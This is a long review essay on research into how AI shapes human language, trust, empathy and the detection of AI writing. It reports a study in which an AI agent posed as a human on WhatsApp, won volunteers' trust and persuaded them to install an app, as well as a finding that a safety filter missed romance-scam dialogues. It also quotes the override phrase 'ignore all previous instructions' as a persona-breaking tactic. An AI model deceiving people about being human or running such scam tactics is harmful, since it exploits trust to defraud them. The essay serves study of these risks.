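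People pick up words from chatbots. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment lasted a single session, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

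AI also influences what people write about. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that each AI suggestion on a topic was associated with about two more words on that topic in participants' own writing, excluding any AI text they had accepted.

Yakura and colleagues looked for the same influence in public speech, and have since extended their analysis to April 2026. They compared the use of "delve" in unscripted podcasts with an estimate based on words whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" 44% more than estimated, but its use later fell to 15% below the estimate. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech but could not establish the cause. Yakura and colleagues' comparison with other words makes ChatGPT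 a more convincing explanation.

"Delve" probably declined partly because people learned to associate it with AI, and partly because OpenAI's later models used it less. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than before.

Academic writing shows a similar rise and fall. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at a leading conference on human–computer interaction. Words typical of AI became much more common around 2024 and then mostly declined. The papers have become harder to read, but that trend began before ChatGPT was released. Their vocabulary also grew more varied. From 2021 the papers shared more phrasing with one another, but by 2026 this had returned to its historical level.

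These results seem to conflict with the experiments reviewed in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), in which people who wrote with AI produced texts that resembled one another, even when they used models from different companies. Both could be right, since the experiments compare people doing similar tasks, while researchers writing for a conference have different subjects and many months to revise. Researchers in human–computer interaction may also be unusually aware of what AI prose sounds like. So far, there is stronger evidence that particular words spread and then go out of fashion than that human and AI writing are merging.

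A reader who has memorised a list of suspicious words can be misled by temporary fashions in vocabulary. Russell and colleagues found that when their experienced readers mistook human writing for AI output, 31% of the explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used words such as "delve" or "crucial".

### How far detection skill can spread and last

Short training has done little to help people recognise AI-written prose. It failed in Shulman and colleagues' experiment, and earlier training described in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) raised accuracy only to about 55%. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that news readers improved over the first 15 to 20 items and got worse after about 30. But the paper also states that each of its 1,054 participants judged at least five items, which is hard to reconcile with its total of 2,318 judgements.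 About 98% of the items were machine-written, so the study is weak evidence about how well people can tell machine writing from human writing.

*Beyond Detection* (2026) argues that students and teachers should learn to recognise AI text as a core skill, and cites the success of Russell and colleagues' experienced readers. But those readers had no training in detection. They apparently learned by writing with AI, so their success doesn't show that a course could teach the skill. More people may learn it as they write with AI, but casual use is probably not enough, since some of the inexperienced readers already used AI for other purposes.

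Readers also need to update their detection skills as models change. The reader who failed to detect o1-pro's writing had reliably detected GPT-4o's only a short time before. Knowing which words AI overuses will go out of date fastest, while the ability to notice invented quotations or empty conclusions may stay useful longer. Writers' ordinary attempts to hide their use of AI have had only a small effect so far. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared pairs of AI-assisted texts in which one writer had been warned about AI detection and the other had not. They judged the warned writer's text to be more human 54% of the time.

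Jakesch and colleagues proposed that developers make AI writing easier to detect by giving their systems "AI accents", ways of writing that readers could recognise without special training. An accent would be harder to remove than a warning at the top of a reply. Shulman and colleagues similarly suggest that AI health advice should leave out the emotional touches that people mistake for a human's.

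A deceiver could still use a model without the accent, or have one rewrite the text. Honest people might also pick up the accent from the chatbots they talk to, as Yakura and colleagues' participants picked up "mug", and come under suspicion for their own writing. An accent would work best as a cue in text from people who did not intend to hide their use of AI.

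## Does an attentive reply still show that someone cares?

Warm wording misled some readers of health advice, and AI can add it to any message. People who want to know whether a friend cares usually look beyond her wording to whether she answers promptly, remembers what they told her last week and asks how it turned out. A stranger who writes well could not easily imitate this, because it takes time and thought, day after day.

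### Why attention was good evidence

Friendship puzzles evolutionary psychologists because people treat their friends more generously than strictly returning favours would justify. That leaves them open to fair-weather friends, who accept help and disappear when it is their turn to help. One possible answer is that people are generous only to those they believe are true friends. *It's the Attention That Counts* (Ohtsubo, Matsumura and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research suggesting that people use a partner's attentiveness to tell true friends from fair-weather ones.

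An attentive reply can show that someone cares because, as Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue, attention is limited. Someone with four free hours in an evening can talk to 16 people for 15 minutes each. To add a seventeenth, they have to drop somebody or give everyone less time. A fair-weather friend will seldom give up that time for months, so a long run of thoughtful replies is evidence that the sender values the relationship and may help when it matters.

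An AI system can talk with millions of people at once without taking attention away from any of them, so its replies don't show that anyone has given anything up. The same problem arises when a friend relies on an AI assistant. Suppose 80% of close friends and 20% of acquaintances used to remember the date of a job interview and send good wishes. Close friends were then four times as likely to send a message, a likelihood ratio of 4. If assistants now track the date and draft the message, and 90% of both groups send one, the ratio falls to 1 and the message no longer helps distinguish close friends from acquaintances.

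### Passing for a person in conversation

Even with unlimited time, an AI system can exploit the trust that people place in attentive friends only if they take it for a person. Researchers usually study this with the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the standard version, a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine at the same time, knowing that one is a machine, and then decides which is human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; results first released in 2025) reports 1,023 such games, each limited to five minutes. The judges were 126 students at one university and 158 people recruited through an online service.

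OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did best, but only when the researchers gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Judges chose it over the real human 73% of the time with the persona, compared with 36% without it. The researchers later ran 396 games of 15 minutes with 205 new people, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

| Machine | Chosen as the human after 5 minutes | Chosen as the human after 15 minutes |
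|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | Not tested |

If judges had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have chosen it as the human half the time. They chose it 73% of the time, so they noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it, as readers did with the AI-written profiles that Jakesch and colleagues selected. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than a real person does. The people GPT-4.5 competed against were not told to play a character, which may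 have put them at a disadvantage.

The extra ten minutes may have helped the judges a little. Judges in the fifteen-minute games, who all came from the online service, chose Llama 56% of the time, compared with 65% for similar judges in the five-minute games. That difference is small enough to be chance, and even with the extra time, the judges did no better than guessing against either modern model.

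The judges mostly asked what people ask a new acquaintance. They made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When explaining their verdicts, they most often mentioned the partner's writing style or how smoothly the conversation had gone. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

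Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because the models had learned from a vast amount of writing about love, grief and physical sensation. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", which can make a chatbot abandon its role. Few judges tried either tactic, and those who did may have been more skilled to begin with. Judges were also more accurate when they noticed how directly a partner handled questions, or that a partner did not know something an AI should know.

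Frequent chatbot users were no better at this than other people, although frequent AI users had been far better at recognising AI-written articles. A few short messages in slang contain less evidence than a full article, and the persona kept the models from writing in their usual polished style. Hearing the partner might have helped, since listeners in the 2025 test of spoken conversations recognised most of the AI systems by their delivery.

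### A week of messages from a stranger

Unlike Jones and Bergen's judges, people who meet someone online usually aren't looking for a machine, and their conversations may go on for weeks. In romance-baiting fraud, a stranger builds a friendship or romance by text message, then steers the victim towards a fake investment platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2026), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them trafficking survivors whom criminal gangs had forced to send the messages. In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust.

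Scam operators also have limited attention, so they look for people who have money, seem lonely and answer readily, and they drop those who seldom reply or keep raising doubts. If AI could hold these conversations cheaply, the gangs would have less reason to drop anyone. None of the 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards described a fraud that AI ran from start to finish, though all reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than the AI services that could replace them.

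The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could win trust in this way. They asked volunteers, mostly from a university community, to message two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. Twenty-two completed the study. The volunteers believed that both partners were human, but one was an AI agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation. Both partners followed a similar plan based on fraudsters' playbooks and kept the relationship platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteers to install a harmless phone app.

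The volunteers trusted the AI partner more than the human partner overall (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would be rare if people trusted both equally). The gap was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection. The gap in perceived reliability could have been chance (p = 0.076). The AI partner persuaded 46% of the volunteers to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partner. One volunteer described the AI as "a very good listener, interested in everything I had to say".

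With 22 volunteers, those percentages mean that about ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. On a standard test for paired choices, that difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The human partner suggested a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app itself. The human partners also had only six hours of training, whereas a working fraudster may have months of practice. And installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings.

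The volunteers also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI rather than the human, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the quality of the AI's replies from the effect of more contact. This is a serious flaw for judging whether AI writes more caring messages than people do, but it matters less for judging whether an AI agent could replace a human fraudster, because much of the agent's advantage is that it always has time to reply.

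Some volunteers had doubts during the week, usually because their partner knew so much. One became suspicious because the answers were so caring, but accepted the partner's explanation. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people could reinterpret oddities they had earlier excused. But guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers must have had real evidence to reinterpret. Levine's truth-default theory would predict this, because little had prompted them to consider deceit seriously before the reveal. A warning may therefore be more useful after a week of exchanging messages than five minutes into a chat.

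Software that screens messages for harmful content did not help detect romance scams. Gressel and colleagues used AI to write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, covering the period before anyone mentions an investment, and ran them through three commercial filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams but only 2% of these dialogues, and it flagged those for reasons unrelated to the fraud. A kind message from a fraudster contains nothing harmful for a filter to find, because only the sender's purpose makes it fraudulent.

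### Feeling heard

AI can also comfort people who know it is AI. In experiments reported in *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a complicated situation in their lives and received a reply from a person or an AI system, labelled, sometimes falsely, as human or AI. They felt more heard when AI had written the reply, but less heard when they believed it came from AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by humans and AI, according to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

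*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, that tested how labeling a reply as human or AI changes people's response to it. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive feelings after reading them. The benefit was smaller if they suspected that the person had used AI.

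The label mattered most for replies that emphasised shared feelings and care. This makes sense, because I can tell whether a reply describes my quarrel with my brother accurately, no matter who wrote it. But "I'm so sad for you" is a claim about the writer, and it can be true only if the writer can feel sad.

The same pattern appeared when people were getting to know each other. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people took part in a text exchange designed to make strangers feel close quickly. AI answers created more closeness than human answers in emotional conversations, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human.

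Outside an experiment, people can often choose whom to confide in. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) gave participants that choice in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In three of their studies, 543 people imagined a series of events, such as a father's death, and each time chose a reply from one of two accurately labelled piles, "human" or "AI". On average, participants chose the human pile 57% to 62% of the time.

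Participants nevertheless rated ChatGPT-4o's replies as more empathic than the human ones. The gap was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when student research assistants had written the human replies. It shrank to about 0.2 points when only the best human replies were used, some of them written by trained crisis responders. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen to see, and the events were imaginary, so the gap may be larger or smaller for people in real distress.

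Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, although they knew which replies were the AI's. In lens model terms, a long, specific reply used to be a valid cue that someone had taken trouble over it. People apparently still read it that way, even when they know ChatGPT produced it in seconds. The more effort participants saw in a reply, the more heard they felt. This link was stronger for human replies, which suggests that knowing that a reply came from an AI weakens the old inference without removing it.

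### Noticing distress and acting on it

People in these text experiments put their troubles into words, but a good friend also notices when someone says "I'm fine" in a voice that shows otherwise. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested whether AI can detect this mismatch. Their June 2026 tests used four systems that take in speech and reply in speech: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni.

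In one test, an AI system played an emergency dispatcher calling back after a dropped call, and the caller said through tears that everything was fine. In another, it played a bank employee checking a transfer of $8,400, which the customer confirmed in a frightened voice. In the third, a caller agreed, with heavy sarcasm, to volunteer for a food drive. The researchers ran each test five times per system. In 59 of the 60 calls, the system acted on the words alone and ended the emergency call, approved the transfer or signed up the volunteer.

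Three of the four systems reliably recognised the emotion when the researchers played them the same opening lines and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. The fourth, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, called the calm customer frightened as often as the frightened one.

Explicit instructions helped in one case. When the researchers told the systems not to approve a transfer based on the customer's words alone if their voice suggested pressure, the systems referred 15 of the 20 frightened customers to other staff. A similar instruction for the emergency calls made the systems more likely to mention the caller's distress, but they still ended 19 of the 20 calls. A caller who heard the dispatcher remark on her crying would reasonably expect help to follow, but when the remark came from these systems, it was almost no evidence that help would.

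The callers' voices were synthetic, although five human listeners heard the intended emotion every time. Bartelds and colleagues did not test human dispatchers or bank staff on the same calls, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would make the same mistakes. The results apply to four products from mid-2026, and a later version may act on what it detects in a caller's voice.

### What care is worth when it costs the giver nothing

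Wenger and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers about whether it matters that an AI system feels nothing. Critics argue that expressions of empathy from a system without emotions are fake, and perhaps deceptive. Others think we should ask how the person receiving them feels. On that view, AI has advantages, since it doesn't tire of other people's troubles and is available to those who have nobody else to talk to.

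People may sometimes benefit from knowing that no human is involved. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 American adults, on support after minor unpleasant events such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged when the support came from AI, and this improved how they felt afterwards. They also expected little empathy from a machine, so its replies tended to exceed their expectations. The researchers measured these effects immediately after each conversation and note that the benefits may change as people get used to AI support.

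A longer trial was less favourable to AI. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes how 296 first-term university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot did no better than the journal, and only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

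The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that people talking to a chatbot don't get the sense that another person knows them. That may explain the result, but the students differed from the chatbot in other ways too. A fellow student needs support as well as giving it, and might turn up in the same lecture or become a friend. However, Raveendhran and Foulk cite a 2025 study by De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Both findings could be right if conversations with AI bring short-term relief that doesn't build up over weeks, but to find out, researchers would need to compare the same chatbot's effects in the short term and over weeks.

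Whether care that takes no effort is worth having depends on what the receiver needs. Someone who wants to put a bad day into words, or to hear that their anger is reasonable, can get that from an effortless reply. It comforts them even if the sympathy isn't real, though a warm manner may also lead people to believe an assistant's factual answers too readily.

A reply that takes no effort does not show whether a person can be relied on. In Ohtsubo and colleagues' account, attentiveness mattered because it helped people identify the friends who would still help when doing so became difficult. An AI companion can ask about a hospital appointment every day for a month without making it any more likely that somebody will drive the patient home.

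This may be why people still want a human reply when a machine's is better written. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants in Rubin and colleagues' research were willing to wait days or even weeks for a response from a person when a chatbot could have answered at once. But that person may ask a chatbot to write the response. The delay will still look like thought, and the reader will probably give the person credit for it.

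## Do people now distrust what is real?

A reader who knows that a chatbot can write a kind reply may not give a friend credit for writing one herself. When a cue weakens, people risk accepting fakes if they still trust it and rejecting what is genuine if they don't.

People have reason to be more suspicious if impostors have become more common, but not just because a cue has weakened. News of convincing fakes may still lead people to doubt everything. This shifts their response criterion, so they call more messages fake, but it doesn't improve their sensitivity (d′), their ability to tell fake from real. The invented figures below are for someone who receives 1,000 messages, 100 of them fake, and whose d′ stays at 1.5.

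| Reader's attitude | Response criterion (c) | Fakes caught, of 100 | Genuine messages rejected, of 900 | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | +0.75 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Neutral | 0 | 77 | 204 | 227 |
| Suspicious | −0.75 | 93 | 450 | 457 |

The suspicious reader catches 16 more fakes than the neutral one but rejects 246 more genuine messages. The extra suspicion is worthwhile only if accepting a fake does at least 15 times as much harm as rejecting a genuine message. That could easily be true of requests for a bank transfer, but hardly of thank-you notes.

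In two survey experiments published in 2022, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow warned some people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to think that real videos were fake, and did not help them spot manipulated ones.

### Thanks and apologies with an AI label

People think less of someone who sends a kind message with AI's help. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested two possible reasons. Readers may take the use of AI as evidence that the sender is cold, or they may treat the message as weaker evidence of warmth. Unkind messages, such as boasts, can distinguish the two explanations. If readers take the use of AI as evidence that the sender is cold, it should make a boast look even worse, but if it only weakens the evidence the message provides, the boast should do the sender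 less harm.

In two experiments, 399 Americans imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John, then read a text message from him about how the fair went. Some saw a note saying that AI had helped write parts of the message. GPT-4 had written all of it, and the wording was the same with or without the note.

In the first experiment, participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to send such a message. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 means the message is no evidence of warmth or coldness. Without the label, John's apology averaged 0.75, which corresponds to a warm person being about three times as likely as a cold person to send it, and a message blaming the participant averaged 0.39. With the label, both averaged 0.50, although the change for the blaming message could have been due to chance.

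In the second experiment, 280 people rated John's warmth on a seven-point scale that covered qualities such as kindness and trustworthiness. The researchers used warmth as their measure of moral character.

| John's message | Warmth without the label | Warmth with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label clearly made John seem less warm when he thanked or apologised. It made him seem slightly warmer when he bragged or blamed, but those rises were not statistically significant. The results count against the idea that using AI always makes a sender look cold, but they don't establish the researchers' further claim that using AI softens the impression left by an unkind message.

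Khadpe and colleagues argue that people expect gratitude and remorse to come easily to someone who really feels them, so they take unaided words as a sign of strong feeling. If AI supplied the words, the reader can't tell whether John is sorry or merely knows that he ought to apologise. Participants' explanations fit this account. Of the 145 reasons they gave for why John might have used AI, 73 were that he needed help finding the right words, and only nine reflected badly on his character. However, the label also lowered ratings of his competence from 4.70 to 4.09, whatever kind of message he had sent.

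### Why people keep quiet about using AI

Competence matters more at work than in a note between friends, and workplace experiments find a more general loss of trust. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Supervisors, professors, analysts and investment funds all lost trust, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology or thought AI accurate.

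Schilke and Reimann think disclosing AI use reduces trust because it shows that someone isn't working the way people expect. Their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides this into three impressions: that the person uses unusual methods, is less committed to the job, and has produced work that is less authentically their own. The University of Arizona notes that the loss of trust may shrink as AI becomes more widespread. Wider use should remove the first impression, but a manager could still think an employee who uses AI every day is taking the easy way out.

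People who used AI lost even more trust when a third party exposed them than when they disclosed it themselves. Suppose an employee loses 10 points of trust by disclosing AI use and 20 by being exposed. A selfish employee then does better on average by hiding it if the chance of exposure is below one in two. Most readers are poor at recognising AI prose, so many employees can expect to get away with hiding it, and mainly the honest ones lose trust.

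Workers' accounts suggest that they are selective about what they hide. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic's AI interviewer had conducted. They examined whether workers protected the cues that colleagues usually draw from their work or let AI obscure them. Workers protected cues about their own voice or ability to answer for the content in 344 cases and let AI obscure them in 464. They protected cues about effort, attention or uncertainty in only 50 cases and let AI obscure them in 822.

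Workers were especially willing to let AI hide what they didn't know. This can harm them too, because a manager can tell from a hesitant question that a new employee needs help. Scientists were much more careful about content, and protected their ability to answer for it nine times as often as they obscured it. One scientist checked every reference because AI had invented about half of the quotations it supplied.

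A language model, GPT-5.4, classified the interviews, and human coders often disagreed with it about whether a worker's ability to answer for the content was at issue. The human coders' own classifications of 50 interviews also showed a large difference between the two groups of cues. The study did not measure whether colleagues became more distrustful, but it suggests they have good reason to stop treating a polished report as evidence of hard work.

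A disclosure can also tell people something they want to know. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 17 teachers and administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan. Interviewees took a statement about AI use as information on whether the teacher had reviewed the work. Several teachers in government schools did not let AI mark quizzes with an answer key because they expected students to look for signs of the teacher's effort. A note explaining what the teacher had checked might therefore reduce trust less than a bare statement that AI was involved, but the interviews did not test this.

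### Faces with an AI label

A label could affect how people see a face as well as what they say about it. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, tested this with 30 people and 240 portraits, half of them AI-generated. The portraits carried a "Made with AI" label, a "Made by a human" label or no label, and some labels were false. The researchers recorded participants' brain activity with scalp electrodes and tracked their eye movements.

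In one study, there was no clear difference between the brain's responses to real and generated faces. An early response, which psychologists associate with noticing something unexpected, tended to be larger when a face had a label. A later response, which they associate with re-evaluation, tended to be larger when the label was false. Both effects were weak, and the range of plausible values for each included zero.

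If viewers were responding to false labels, they must have had some sense of where a face really came from. They may well have, because the researchers had chosen generated faces that earlier raters found artificial-looking. The similar brain responses are therefore poor evidence that people can't tell such faces from real ones.

The eye movements gave clearer results. People's eyes stopped about 4% more often on generated faces that had a label, and each stop was about 5% shorter. The number of stops hardly changed for real faces. Viewers may have been looking back to check the label against the face, but the experiment did not measure whether they trusted the face less.

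Mitrevska and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that did measure trust, by Jakesch and colleagues in 2019. It used Airbnb host profiles that were all written by people. Readers who were told that AI had written a profile trusted the host less, but only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Almost everything people read online is now a mixture of human and AI writing.

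### The liar's dividend

In 2019 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron pointed out that once the public knows convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can more easily dismiss it as fabricated. They called this benefit the liar's dividend. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) notes that even a denial nobody quite believes may cause delay and force the other side into expensive disputes between experts.

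*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability that a recording is fake after it has passed the available checks. Suppose a detection program catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings. If 100 of 1,000 recordings are fake, 810 genuine ones and 20 fakes will pass, so 2.4% of those that pass are fake. If the public believes that 500 are fake, it will expect 450 genuine recordings and 100 fakes to pass, and put the probability at 18%. A liar who dismisses a genuine recording as fake can therefore benefit from exaggerated reports of how common fakes are, even if the number of fakes stays the same.

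In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether it helps politicians to call true stories about them false. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched a report of a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician called the story false. In one version, the politician said nobody can know what is true any more, and in another, the politician accused opponents of a smear.

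When a politician called a written report misinformation, both versions of the claim raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that also tested video. In the first of these experiments, about 44% of people refused to support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% for one who claimed misinformation. Such claims also worked better than an apology.

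The same claims mostly failed after people had watched video. The appeal to uncertainty had no measurable effect in either experiment. The accusation against opponents had none in 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. More people had heard of deepfakes by then, but partisan feeling was also strong, and the researchers could not tell which explained the increase.

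The results for written reports provide little evidence about AI, since people could invent quotations long before chatbots existed. A plain denial that didn't mention misinformation may also have worked nearly as well as one that did. The video results are more relevant, but they date from when few people had seen a convincing generated video.

A newer experiment did find an effect with video. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a study from early 2024 in which 182 people in Germany saw a genuine clip of one of two little-known American politicians slurring their words in a speech. Participants read that the politician was allegedly drunk, then saw either a claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership at 4.39 or 4.07, depending on the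 politician, while those who saw the apology rated it at about 3.

But an apology confirms that the politician was drunk, and the experiment had no group in which the politician said nothing. The difference may therefore show how much an apology hurts a politician rather than how much the lie helps. Only about a sixth of the difference was associated with a stronger belief that somebody had manipulated the clip. In one sign of wider doubt, viewers were on average undecided about whether the clip was genuine even after one of the politicians had apologised.

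Some politicians have dismissed real recordings as AI-generated. According to the Brennan Center, an Indian politician said in 2023 that embarrassing recordings of him were AI-generated, but research teams agreed that at least one was authentic. In September 2025, Fortune reported that President Trump had called a video of someone throwing bags from a White House window "probably AI-generated", although his staff had confirmed that it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI", according to Sentinel Colorado's *Artificial intelligence, apparently, is the new "fake news"*. On the same day, Venezuela's communications minister questioned footage of an American strike.

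Other cases are harder to judge. After riots in France in October 2026, President Macron accused foreign politicians of spreading AI-generated images of the unrest. Popular AI (2026) complains in *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* that he did not say which images he meant. Fabricated and genuine pictures can circulate together, so his statement may have been true and still cast doubt on real footage.

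People also doubt genuine recordings when nobody in them has denied anything. In March 2026, Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026) described how, after rumours of his death, Israel's prime minister had to show that he was alive and that his image was not AI-generated. In September, fact-checkers at Lead Stories investigated a clip of the actor Mel Gibson criticising two Californian politicians. The clip was real and came from a podcast recorded the year before. These cases show that such suspicion exists and takes work to answer, but they don't show how many people shared it.

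### False accusations of using AI

Ordinary writers accused of using AI seldom have fact-checkers to clear them. In a 2023 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detection programs on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the programs wrongly labeled 61% of the essays AI-generated, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one program. The programs made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

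The AI detectors flagged predictable wording, which writers with smaller vocabularies tend to use more. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the share flagged as AI-written fell to about 12%.

Those programs are now old. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 English texts, which shows that detection need not treat honest writers so badly. But the result does not show how often it would wrongly flag non-native writers, and it does not help someone whose accuser relies on an older program or a hunch. In 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays and withheld grades based on its answers, although ChatGPT had no record it could check.

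Human readers make such mistakes too. Even the experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study sometimes suspected a person of using AI because of a word such as "crucial". In three experiments with profiles of fictional freelance writers, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) found that participants who suspected a freelancer of using AI rated the writing lower and were less willing to hire the person. This happened across all the groups tested, with only some evidence that participants suspected certain groups more than others. A freelancer who has not used AI can therefore lose work because of a false suspicion, and often cannot disprove it.

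### Has trust in general fallen?

Some surveys show falling trust, but not in a pattern that points clearly to AI. Gallup found that 28% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 2025, the lowest figure on record, down from 40% in 2020. But the figure had already dropped to 32% in 2016, long before ChatGPT. The Reuters Institute's survey of news audiences in dozens of countries found that the share who trusted most news most of the time stayed at 40% in 2023, 2024 and 2025, while generative AI was spreading.

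Trust in other people has also been steady in recent years. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who say most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, and was still 34% in 2023–24.

The experiments on the liar's dividend support the same conclusion. Schiff and colleagues generally found no effect of false claims of misinformation on trust in the media, and neither did Grohmann and colleagues. In the German experiment, people who thought the real clip was manipulated trusted the media slightly less, but they may have been distrustful before they saw it. A single claim in a survey is also weak evidence about the effect of hearing such claims for years.

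People in detection experiments do not usually call everything fake. Even when researchers told them to look for AI, viewers of the newest generated videos and readers of LinkedIn posts leaned towards judging items to be real. The harm to genuine messages is still considerable, because listeners in several experiments rejected about a third of real voices as fake.

The evidence supports the conclusion that people discount particular messages when a label, an accusation or a recent warning gives them a reason to, but not that trust has collapsed in general. Surveys could easily miss this effect, because their questions are about the news or people in general. For example, a father could give Pew the same answer as ten years ago and still hesitate when his daughter calls in tears, unsure whether the voice is hers.

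## What happens to courts, universities and journals that relied on these cues?

A father who doubts that a voice is his daughter's can delay his decision until he has reached her some other way. Judges, examiners and editors have less freedom to do this, because they must decide about strangers by a deadline, largely from documents, photographs and recordings. Many also judge people by their writing.

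Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, call it "decoupling" when AI lets someone produce a text without doing the work that used to go into it. That work could give evidence about the writer, develop the writer's thinking, or be part of what made the text count, and it could do all three for a single text.

| Text | Evidence about the writer | Development of the writer | What makes the text count |
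|---|---|---|---|
| Student essay or thesis | Shows what the student knows | Working out the argument teaches the student | A thesis is the candidate's own achievement |
| Apology | Shows that the writer cares | Makes the writer think about the harm | The writer's own effort makes the words an apology |
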